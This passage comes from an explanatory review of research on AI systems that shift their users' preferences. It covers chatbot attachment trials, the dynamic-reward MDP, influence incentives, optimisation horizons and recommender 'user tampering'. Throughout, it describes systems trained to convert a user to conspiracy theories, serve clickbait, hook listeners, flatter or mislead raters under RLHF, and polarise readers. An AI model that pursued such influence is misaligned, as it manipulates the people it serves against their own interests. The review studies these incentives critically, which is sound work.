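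The measures of wanting moved the other way. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, and those with warm versions scored about 6 points higher. Sadness rose during the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warm versions. But the rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Being sorry to lose something is a sign of attachment, but it doesn't necessarily mean wanting more of it than before.

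A better measure was how much participants wanted AI companionship in the future, which they reported before and after the trial. The warm versions raised this by about 6 points relative to the cold ones, after adjustment for the earlier answers. Discussing personal matters rather than politics raised it by 7.5 points. Because participants were randomly assigned and answered both before and after, this is some of the best evidence that chatbots can change what their users say they want. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effect, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth with the strongest effect.

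It is less clear how long the change lasts, because participants answered at the end of a month of daily use. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later, and the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their answers. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that the change needs repeated exposure. But a single conversation could also have had an effect that faded during the month without the chatbot, whereas the daily users had just been using theirs when they answered. Asking the daily users again a month after the trial would help decide between the two explanations.

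Participants' behavior at the end gives weaker support than their statements. The researchers offered them the chance to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time, and 44% accepted. On average, people with warm versions were no more likely to accept than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. They describe 23% as showing signs of dependency, meaning that liking fell while wanting rose. Trends based on a handful of weekly answers are noisy, so some people with no real change would fall into this group by chance. Much of the pattern also appeared without relationship-seeking behaviour, so the 23% cannot all be attributed to that behaviour. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who use a warm version rather than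 a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For personal conversations with a warm version, compared with political ones with a cold version, they estimate one additional case for every 11 people.

Wanting to use a chatbot more could still be good for someone, as wanting to exercise more is. But after four weeks, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

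### Does heavy use create dependence?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied attachment to chatbots in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to choose topics freely, receive personal daily prompts or receive impersonal ones.

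The chatbot's design affected how much people used it. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Average use barely changed during the four weeks, so there is no sign here that using the chatbot made people want to use it more. The five-minute daily minimum makes this hard to interpret, because it would have kept people talking even if they had lost interest, and average use across all groups was only slightly above it.

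People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their starting levels. They also socialised less. But the study did not assign how long people talked, so, as with the heavy TikTok users, their troubles may have led to the heavier use rather than the reverse. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less during the study, but they all used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused these changes.

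Fang and colleagues also report that, for the same amount of use, people with the voice versions were less dependent than people with text. Adjusting for use makes this weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Six minutes a day was ordinary for users of the expressive voice but well above average for text users. Comparing people with equal use may therefore mean comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who might have been more prone to dependence anyway.

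The trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence among people given personal topics than among those who chose their own, while Kirk and colleagues found that people relied on the chatbot more when discussing personal matters than when discussing politics. The different comparison groups probably explain much of this. People who choose their own topics may well pick something that matters to them, whereas few people become attached to a chatbot by discussing politics.

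Interviews describe how use develops outside a trial. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI romantic partners said their conversations became longer and more frequent as the relationship deepened. They valued a partner who was always available, asked little of them and could hear their troubles without being burdened. These are recollections from people whose relationships had developed, and people who got bored with a companion after a week would describe a different experience.

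*From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for help with their relationships, found that participants who thought the chatbot had helped them tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned to manage without it, and others had become wary of relying on something that praised them so often. A fall in use can therefore mean that a chatbot worked, even though a measure of success based on minutes of use would count it as a failure.

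### Slow changes

The trials of attachment and flattery lasted three or four weeks, and participants talked to the chatbots on the researchers' schedule. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently, and that those willing to take part for weeks may differ from those who aren't. Records of ordinary use avoid these problems, but they can't show what caused a change, and companies keep most of them private. Researchers can simulate users for as long as they like, but the simulated behaviour becomes less realistic the longer the simulation runs.

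Mitchell and colleagues are particularly concerned about influence spread across many conversations, each harmless when read alone. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with a group whose goals would also be changing, for other reasons.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) suggests how slow influence might work, starting with an imagined scene. An office worker has made a serious mistake, and her manager wants a written explanation by morning. She tells her chatbot, which has helped her for months, that she is too tired to write it. The chatbot expresses sympathy, reminds her that her job is at risk, lists her past achievements and offers an outline. She refuses several times, then gives in. They finish the report in half an hour, and she feels rather proud and trusts the chatbot more.

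Yao explains the scene by distinguishing the literal meaning of a message from what a system infers about its writer. The system's inferences shape its replies, which stay in the conversation and shape later inferences. Eventually the accumulated inferences outweigh the latest message, and the system treats "I don't want to do it" as a request for an easier way to do it. The process is hard to notice because the user feels that the chatbot understands her better and better.

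This is a hypothesis, and Yao reports no measurements to support it. Yao cites a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even an idealised, rational user can come to believe something false. That is evidence about beliefs in a model, and it doesn't measure how often real conversations go this way. The account also assumes that systems select whichever reply will keep the user talking, but whether they do depends on how developers trained them.

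It is also unclear whether the worker's preferences changed at all. The chatbot's picture of her may have changed while she weighed a night's sleep against her job and decided that the job mattered more. Researchers could test for a change in the chatbot's picture by sending the same refusal to a chatbot with months of history and to a fresh copy, then comparing the replies. They would have to study the worker herself to find out whether her preferences had changed.

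Trials so far give the account little support. Kirk and colleagues found few effects of memory, though a month may be too short for the process that Yao describes. Their participants also felt less understood over the weeks, whether or not the chatbot had memory. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people did feel increasingly understood, especially by the sycophantic chatbot, but the researchers erased its history after every conversation.

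## What does a fixed reward optimise when the user's preferences move?

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot to give people what they want, but a month of talking to it makes them want to talk to it more than they did at the start. An ordinary reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each step a single score, so training has to use their earlier preferences, their later ones or some mixture of the two, even if the developer never considers which.

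### Adding the person to the model

The dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, of Carroll and colleagues makes this choice explicit. It keeps the states and actions of the ordinary MDP and adds a set of cognitive states, Θ. The letter θ stands for any one of them. The transition rule then covers the world and the person together:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person's cognitive state moves from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. Instead of a single reward function, there is one for each cognitive state, written R_θ(s, a, s′).

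Each of these reward functions scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a man may decide at breakfast that the barman should refuse him a fifth drink that night, then think the opposite at midnight. The DR-MDP has two scores for that single refusal, one based on his preferences at breakfast and the other on his preferences at midnight.

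Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if developers applied it to a person in state θ. Current methods don't separate hunger from taste, so the reward function in this model can change without the person's preferences changing. They also assume that the developers know all the reward functions and how people move between them, which nobody does in practice. This assumption makes the developers' task easier than it is, so any problem that remains isn't due to a lack of data.

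For each θ, we can find the policy that earns the highest total reward when R_θ scores every step. Sometimes the same policy is best for every reachable θ, meaning every θ that has some chance of occurring under some policy. For example, Alice's view of burgers depends on whether she is calm or hungry, but in either state she would rather the app didn't charge her twice. If no policy is best for every reachable θ, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*. An ordinary MDP can't be ambiguous in this way, because it has only one reward function. In an earlier abstract, Carroll and colleagues called current alignment methods "ill-posed" because they leave open whether a system should serve a person's past, present or future self.

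### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would become a conspiracy theorist if a system showed them to him. Only Bob's cognitive state changes in this example. At every step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in the conspiracy theorist's state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state.

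| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from Carroll and colleagues' story about a personal trainer, which they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

Original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while altered Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped being one. Over five steps, original Bob would give constant inaction 50 points and constant conspiracies −500. Altered Bob would give constant inaction −500 and constant conspiracies +500. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

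### Scoring the same history three ways

A *history* records every state, action and cognitive state from beginning to end. Calling a policy optimal requires a rule that assigns each history a number. The usual sum of rewards is such a rule only once we specify which cognitive state θ to use when scoring each step. Consider a three-step history in which the person starts in θ₀ and ends in θ₃.

Under *real-time reward*, the person scores each step in the state she is in when it happens:

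R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃)

Under *initial reward*, the person as she was at the start scores everything:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃)

Under *final reward*, the person as she is at the end scores everything in retrospect:

R_θ₃(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₃(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₃(s₂, a₂, s₃)

Longer histories add more terms of the same kind. The table shows the totals for Bob when he starts in his original state. If the system never influences him, all three sums are equal because he never changes. Policies that mix the two actions never score higher than the better of the two pure policies.

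| Steps | Never influence | Always influence: real-time | Always influence: initial | Always influence: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | −400 | 400 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | −500 | 500 |

Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy video scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later one scores 90 more. Converting Bob therefore gives a higher total from the third step onwards. If original Bob scored inaction at 0 instead of 10, the two policies would tie at two steps and conversion would still win at three. Under initial reward, conversion never beats inaction. Under final reward, it does so from the first step, because one video is enough to convert Bob, and converted Bob gives that video +100 in retrospect.

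Bob's greater enjoyment after the first step justifies the real-time total only if a point from altered Bob is worth as much as a point from original Bob. Carroll and colleagues show why this assumption matters with a case in which both selves prefer inaction to influence by the same margin. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the altered self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The optimal policy keeps influencing the person, which neither self wants, because the altered self scores both actions higher.

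When those scores come from comparisons, they don't measure well-being on a common scale, so they can't show that the altered self is better off. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the differences between scores. A developer who fitted a separate model to each cognitive state could therefore shift all the scores in either model up or down without fitting the data any worse, and the shift could decide whether changing the person was optimal. Final reward has the same weakness, but initial reward doesn't, because the same initial self scores every policy.

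Another defence is that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so terrible, original Bob would have scored it lower than −100. If he scored it at −1,000, conversion would be worthwhile only from the thirteenth step. But altered Bob could raise his own score to +1,000, which would make conversion worthwhile from the third step again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two Bobs could keep answering each other with more extreme scores forever.

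### Who supplies the score in practice

Developers rarely choose between these sums deliberately. The choice follows from who gives the feedback and when.

A recommender that earns one point per click has a fixed reward rule, but whether Bob clicks depends on the state he is in that day. If developers train it by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over many steps, it maximises a sum that resembles real-time reward. The resemblance holds only if a click reflects Bob's evaluation of the recommendation at that moment, which it doesn't when he clicks out of habit. Carroll and colleagues also note that most recommenders in use count only immediate engagement. The number of steps counted matters a great deal, as Bob's table shows.

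Initial reward resembles training against a reward model that developers learn once and never update. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie. The developers first learn a reward model of what Charlie likes to hear, then train the chatbot to maximise that reward over long simulated conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. This setup matches initial reward only if the learning stage leaves Charlie's preferences unchanged and all his ratings come from the same cognitive state.

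Standard RLHF is harder to classify. Raters compare answers after reading them, and an answer may change a rater's mind as she reads. If every word counts as a step, she judges the answer from the state she is in after the last word, which resembles final reward. An answer that flatters or misleads her can then score well because it has won her over. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this stretches the idea of preference change. This interpretation also requires every rater to return to the same starting state before each new answer. The incentive is to change the rater's mind, not the user's. Whether the trained chatbot also changes its users' minds depends on how the behaviour it learned from raters carries over to them.

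If a step is a whole reply, Carroll and colleagues instead list standard RLHF under an objective that looks only one step ahead. If users gave every reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and training maximised the total over a conversation, the objective would resemble real-time reward. With a single rating for the whole conversation, it would resemble final reward. Which objective RLHF optimises therefore depends on who rates what, and at which point in the conversation.

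All these matches rest on three further simplifying assumptions. The first is that the information available to the system reveals the person's cognitive state. Years of viewing history might come close to revealing it, but a prompt and two answers reveal very little about the stranger who rated the answers. The second is that people in the same cognitive state respond and change in the same way. The third is that training covers enough people and situations for the system to handle new ones.

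When these conditions fail, the learned reward mixes people and cognitive states, as it did with Alice's calm and hungry judgements. With Bob's numbers, suppose the learned score for each action is the average of ratings from people like original Bob and people like altered Bob. If the two groups are the same size, showing conspiracies scores 0 and doing nothing scores −45, so the best policy is to show everyone conspiracies. If three quarters of the raters are like original Bob, the scores are −50 and −17.5, and the best policy is to do nothing. The best policy changes when people like original Bob make up about 65% of the raters.

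Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that an accidental mixture would balance a person's different selves correctly, and they regard their cleaner matches as favourable interpretations of current practice. That seems reasonable, though some mixtures in this example protect Bob. The example shows that the make-up of the rating pool can determine whether the system converts him.

### Reward lock-in

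Initial reward looked safe in the table because Bob started with preferences that most people would want to protect. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function, the best policy under initial reward is to show him conspiracies forever. If he then loses interest by chance, he scores the videos at −100, but the system keeps using his old scores, so the best policy is to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, the entrenchment of whatever preferences a person held when the developers learned the reward. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", in which advanced AI freezes the values of a whole society, and applied it to one person using one system over time.

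Lock-in can also prevent a change before it starts. Carroll and colleagues describe a thought experiment based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which a human and a robot make onion soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The human at first enjoys only the deliveries, but doing a task makes him like it more, and carrying a single onion would shift half of his enjoyment to onions. A robot that optimises initial reward has an incentive to keep him away from the onions, even when carrying one would raise the team's score. A robot that optimises real-time reward has the opposite incentive. It can block the plates until he starts carrying onions, because a player who likes onions has three things to enjoy per soup instead of one.

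Some people want to be held to their initial preferences, as Alice did when she first asked for help with her diet. An assistant that optimised her initial reward would do as she asked. Optimising Bob's initial reward would also cater to his conspiracy theories, because the formula treats a considered commitment the same as an opinion someone happened to hold when the developers asked.

### When honouring a preference changes it

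Initial reward can give a system an incentive to change a person, even though the person's later preferences never enter the sum. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

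Derek's original reward function favours a life of poetry, so the best policy under initial reward is to get him writing and keep him writing. This turns him into someone who doesn't want to be a poet. He would then score each step at −10, but initial reward doesn't count his new scores, so the best policy would be the same even if they were −10,000. Optimising initial reward can therefore make the total real-time reward arbitrarily low.

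Derek's preferences change as a side effect of giving him what he wanted, but in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system changes a man's preferences in order to satisfy his original ones. The man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, and he scores this at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he will drink two, which his original self scores at 0. The anxious man scores the same situation at −5, because he worries and still misses his target. Under initial reward, the best policy is to make him anxious, since he can drink two units only if he aims for three. Carroll and colleagues concede that the example is rather implausible, but a fitness app that sets inflated targets because its users always fall short would work in much the same way.

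These examples show that serving a person's initial preferences can move her away from them, but not that it is always wrong to change someone's preferences. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and a friend who pushed him to write might be doing him a favour.

Optimising final reward gives an even stranger result for Derek. With more than one step, the best policy is to encourage him to write until the last step and then stop. He gives up poetry, his old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time.

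### Putting the cognitive state into the state

An engineer might object that none of this needs a new formalism. The state of an MDP can include anything that matters, so one could add Bob's cognitive state θ to the existing state s and define a single reward function over the pair (s, θ). That fixed function could assign conspiracy videos a reward of −100 when Bob is in his original cognitive state and +100 when he is in his altered one.

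This produces an ordinary MDP, but it maximises the total in the real-time column of Bob's table, so converting him still gives the higher total from the third step. Carroll and colleagues make this point, and add that the new formulation doesn't settle how to score the step on which Bob changes, since he starts it in one cognitive state and finishes it in another. If the step is scored using the state he finishes in, the first video earns +100 instead of −100, and converting him gives the higher total from the first step.

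The function could instead give conspiracy videos −100 whatever state Bob is in, which would protect original Bob and override altered Bob's preferences. So the enlarged state can express a solution, but someone still has to choose it. Carroll and colleagues prefer the DR-MDP for comparing such choices because it keeps original Bob's view of what happens to altered Bob as a separate number. Combining the two sets of scores into a single function hides the disagreement between them.

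### Scoring whole histories

Perhaps the score should depend on how Bob came to like conspiracies. Someone who becomes interested after reading widely is in a different position from someone whose feed wore him down, even if both now give the next video +100. The reward can differ between these two cases if it depends on the whole history, but not if it depends only on the current step.

Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole histories can be expressed as an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. In their construction, each state records everything that has happened so far, including the person's cognitive states. Every step earns zero reward except the last, which earns the score the rule gives to the completed history. A policy is therefore optimal in the MDP exactly when it is optimal under the rule.

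A fixed reward can take account of changing preferences. It can, for instance, penalise a system for changing a user's mind in particular ways. The problem is what developers choose to reward. A count of clicks, for example, doesn't record how the user came to click.

Writing a better rule is hard. Suppose a history scores zero if the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and otherwise scores its total real-time reward. Over five steps, doing nothing scores 50 and converting Bob scores zero, so the system does better by doing nothing.

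The personal trainer example shows the difficulty with this rule. When Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants it to nudge her, even on days when she will be too tired to welcome it. Her scores are the same as those in Bob's table, with nudges in place of conspiracies, so the rule that protects Bob also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her and the video service to leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on scores and transitions must treat the two cases the same.

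A rule that names exercise and conspiracy theories handles only those two examples. A social media feed may also influence people's hobbies, holiday plans and politics, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an acceptable rule for every case. Even Diana's case isn't obvious, since a tired woman may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

Developers could instead learn the rule by asking people to rate whole histories. But each person gives the rating at a particular time. Bob will condemn a history in which he is converted if he rates it before the conversion, and approve of it if he rates it afterwards. Asking him both times gives two answers and no way to combine them. Developers who use history-based rewards therefore still have to choose between the initial and final reward when they decide when to collect ratings.

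Users could at least rate the change in their preferences itself. In Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDP, Bob scores what the system does, so he can object to conspiracy videos but not directly to becoming a conspiracy theorist. They suggest extending the model so that people can score changes from one reward function to another. Bob could then say he is happy to change his mind because of good evidence, but not because the same claim appeared in his feed every night for a month. However, his view of what counts as good evidence is also part of his cognitive state, and a month of conspiracy videos may well change it.

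## When does training reward a system for changing its users?

Training rewards a system for changing a user only if the changed user brings in more reward than the unchanged one would have. Suppose a music service is scored on listening time, and it plays a listener an unfamiliar singer who becomes his favourite. If he listens for exactly as long as he would have otherwise, his new taste adds nothing to the service's score, so training doesn't favour the recommendation that caused it.

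### Influence compared with doing nothing

People also change without a system's influence, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. Under inaction, each possible sequence of the person's cognitive states has some probability. A policy *influences* the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

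The definition requires every optimal policy to change the user. If changing her and leaving her alone tie for the highest score, that does not count as an incentive, even though training could settle on either. The definition also does not cover suboptimal policies, which are what most real training produces.

Inaction is hard to define for a recommender. A blank page, a chronological feed and a list ranked by other users' votes are all plausible baselines, and each would affect people differently. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat vote-ranked news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The experiments on X and Facebook used chronological feeds as the baseline, so they measured influence relative to those feeds rather than to having no feed.

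### Side effects and incentives

This definition of an influence incentive is deliberately broad. For example, if a system earns reward only for acting unpredictably, its best policy is to recommend things at random, which will change people in ways that doing nothing wouldn't. Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive, even though the system would earn just as much if nobody's tastes changed. Everitt and other researchers who study incentives with causal diagrams would therefore call the changes a side effect.

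Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad definition because they doubt that side effects are generally milder than influence that raises the reward. That is a good reason to monitor both. But a developer could, at least in principle, prevent changes that are side effects without lowering the reward, whereas training will work against any attempt to prevent changes that raise it.

Even then, training may never find a policy that takes advantage of the changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) drew this distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, several years before the DR-MDP was introduced. They studied *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A news service that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its readers better, or by making its readership more predictable. It can make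 its readership more predictable by changing what readers like, or by driving away the unpredictable ones, which doesn't require any individual's preferences to change.

They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. The algorithm *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, the incentive to drive away unpredictable readers may be present but hidden from an algorithm whose training doesn't take into account which readers come back.

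Krueger and colleagues don't think it is always bad for a system to change its own data. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to do so by preventing the crashes it predicts.

### How far ahead the training looks

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps of reward that training counts. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system trained on the reward from only the next five recommendations cannot learn a plan that needs fifty to change someone's mind. A short horizon also limits good influence, such as teaching someone algebra, which takes more than five exercises.

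A longer horizon can also make training reward a system for influencing its users. Suppose an audio app can recommend a song, which always holds a listener for 10 minutes, or an episode of a serial. A newcomer listens to her first episode for only 2 minutes, but it hooks her, and every later episode holds her for 30. The first episode therefore brings the app 8 fewer minutes of listening than a song would, and each later episode brings 20 more.

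More generally, suppose that influence costs c on the first step and gains g on each later step. Over H steps, there are H − 1 later steps, so influence pays when

(H − 1)g − c > 0, which means H > 1 + c/g.

For the app, the threshold is 1 + 8/20 = 1.4, so training rewards hooking the newcomer as soon as it counts two recommendations. In the conspiracy example, the loss was 110 and the gain 90, which gives a threshold of about 2.2, so converting Bob led to a higher total reward from the third step on. If hooked listeners stayed only six seconds longer than they would for a song, the gain would be 0.1 minutes and the threshold 81. If hooking someone took k steps at the same loss, the threshold would be k times as high.

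Many systems have no fixed last step and multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If the gains continue forever, their discounted total is gγ/(1 − γ), and influencing the user increases total reward when γ exceeds c/(c + g). This threshold is about 0.29 for the app, and about 0.988 if the gain is only 0.1 minutes.

Carroll and colleagues prove a related result (Theorem 1) for settings with two cognitive states. It assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the person can't change back once influenced. Suppose that, after the system has influenced her, some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward per step than any policy that never influences her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy influences her, because doing so loses a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage grows with every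 further step and eventually exceeds that loss.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and real people often change back. If a listener tires of serials after m episodes, hooking her increases total reward only if the gain from those episodes, mg, is greater than c, the reward lost by hooking her. Extending the horizon beyond those episodes adds no further gain. The incentive therefore depends on how long changes last, and experiments on chatbots suggest that many fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, more than half of GPT-4o's persuasive effect had disappeared after a month.

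A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to influence users. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, like a craze that wears off. Influence scores higher than doing nothing if training counts between 6 and 15 steps. With a shorter horizon, the gains don't make up for the early losses, and a longer one includes later steps, when the craze has become a nuisance and loses points.

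### Clickbait

In the clickbait example, a misleading headline wins a click but leaves the reader disillusioned with the service. Suppose an honest headline earns 5 points from a trusting reader and a misleading one earns 8. After a misleading headline, she no longer trusts honest ones, and they earn only 1 point. A system that counts only one step will choose the misleading headline. Over two steps, a misleading headline followed by an honest one earns 8 + 1 = 9, whereas two honest headlines earn 10.

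But the best two-step policy is to show her an honest headline and then a misleading one, which earns 13. She loses trust only after the last step, so training doesn't count the loss. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern under real-time reward with a fixed number of steps, where the best policy is honest until the end and then switches to clickbait. If the system instead plans afresh at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never reaches a last step in its plan and keeps showing honest news. A platform that counts reward only until the end of each session might therefore favour clickbait as the session closes.

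Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and they cite a 2019 talk from the company as evidence that this worked. They also warn that a horizon long enough to reveal the harm from clickbait might be long enough for a system to learn to make people addicted. Addiction takes time to build and may keep raising engagement for years, so the engagement data might never show that causing it was a mistake.

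### Is it safer to count only one step?

In the clickbait example, a *myopic* system, which optimizes only the next step's reward, still changed the reader. It therefore has an influence incentive under the broad definition. But her loss of trust did not increase its reward, because training rewarded only the click. The system would have chosen the same headline even if her trust had survived.

So myopic reward gives limited protection. It removes the app's incentive to hook a newcomer on the serial, because the 30-minute episodes come later and don't count. But it doesn't prevent side effects, and it rewards catering to whatever the user prefers at the moment, including a taste for conspiracy theories. It also makes the system less useful, because an app that never accepts a short-term loss won't recommend a difficult album that takes three hearings to enjoy.

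The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If one step covers a single headline, most changes in the reader will come too late to affect that step's reward, but over a whole conversation the system may have time to change the user's mind and be rewarded for it within the same step. Carroll and colleagues give flattery by chatbots as an example of influence that needs no planning beyond the next reply.

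Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between removing the reward for changing people and rewarding a system for keeping them as they are. They think removing the reward is often better, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### Myopic systems that act as if they plan

Some systems that seem myopic are judged on results over a long horizon. By 2016, YouTube was choosing videos partly by how much watch time they would produce over the whole session. Such a system recommends one item at a time without an explicit plan, but its prediction for each item includes what usually happens afterwards, which depends on what the system recommends next.

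The audio app shows how retraining can turn this into a long-term strategy. Suppose sessions contain three items, and the app starts by recommending songs, with an occasional serial episode as an experiment. A newcomer who gets an episode followed by two songs listens for 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for three songs. After retraining, the app therefore keeps recommending songs to newcomers. But the experiments also hooked a few listeners, and the app learns from their data that episodes hold them longer than songs do, so it now gives them episodes.

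Now a newcomer who is shown an episode as an experiment will be shown more episodes afterwards, and her session lasts 2 + 30 + 30 = 62 minutes. At the next retraining, the app learns to begin every newcomer's session with the serial. At each step it picked the item with the highest predicted watch time, and nobody instructed it to build a habit in its users.

Carroll and colleagues show that this loop of deploying, recording and retraining matches *policy improvement*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges on the policy that is best over the whole period covered by the recommender's measure of success. They suggest treating the longest period in that measure as the recommender's real horizon. In practice, predictions are noisy, audiences change, and platforms filter and reshuffle the results, so nobody knows how closely real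 systems approach that policy.

Even a measure that covers only one step may not be enough. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point on the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should consider only the current round and never cooperate.

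Simple learners almost always passed the test, but many failed under *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that cooperate keep collecting points from their earlier choices, so they tend to score well and get copied. Selection between learners therefore favors choices that raise later scores, even though each learner's own training is still myopic.

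A common algorithm called Q-learning failed without any such selection, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. Because this learner usually repeated its previous action, most of its cooperation came right after a round in which it had also cooperated, when it was collecting the extra point. Its estimate for cooperation therefore included a reward that was due to the previous round's action. A recommender could make a similar error if it mostly shows football to people it has already turned into fans and counts their clicks as evidence that football is worth showing.

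Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. They assumed that showing an article increases interest in its topic, and that readers use the service more when its top article interests them. They trained simple recommenders to predict clicks, with and without population-based training. The recommenders trained with it became accurate sooner, but they also changed the readership faster and changed readers' interests more. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training led to more change when accuracy was above 60% and less change when it was lower.

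The result shows that a different training procedure can increase the simulated shift in readers while the measure of success stays the same. A company that approved a recommender after checking its reward function could miss this increase. The result doesn't show that news services change their readers, because the researchers built the shift into the simulation.

As a remedy, they tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefits of its earlier choices. This brought cooperation close to normal levels in the small test, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the simulated news service.

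### A recommender that learned to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies systems designed to plan over many steps. It starts with a causal diagram in which recommendations affect what the system records about a user, and that record determines the reward, usually through clicks. The diagram also includes the user's opinions, which the system never observes directly. For example, two students might both click on three articles about student politics, one because his friends are in the photographs and the other because she cares about politics. Their records are identical, but an article about national politics will probably interest only her.

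Recommendations can change these hidden opinions, which then affect later clicks and so the reward. Because the diagram contains this path, a system may be able to get more reward by changing what its users think. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. They say that tampering is *learnable* if changing opinions would raise the expected reward. A system *exploits* it if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected users' later preferences. Researchers can test this clearly in a simulation by training the system with and without that effect, but platforms can't remove the effect for real users.

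They looked for this behaviour in a simulated service that made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The system earned one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999. It knew only how often it had recommended each source and how often the user had clicked. The researchers trained it on five users with these initial chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
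|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing user received a right-wing recommendation, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing content was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than one, with the chance capped at 75%. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users, but centrist users could not be polarised. The researchers based the polarisation rule on a 2018 experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

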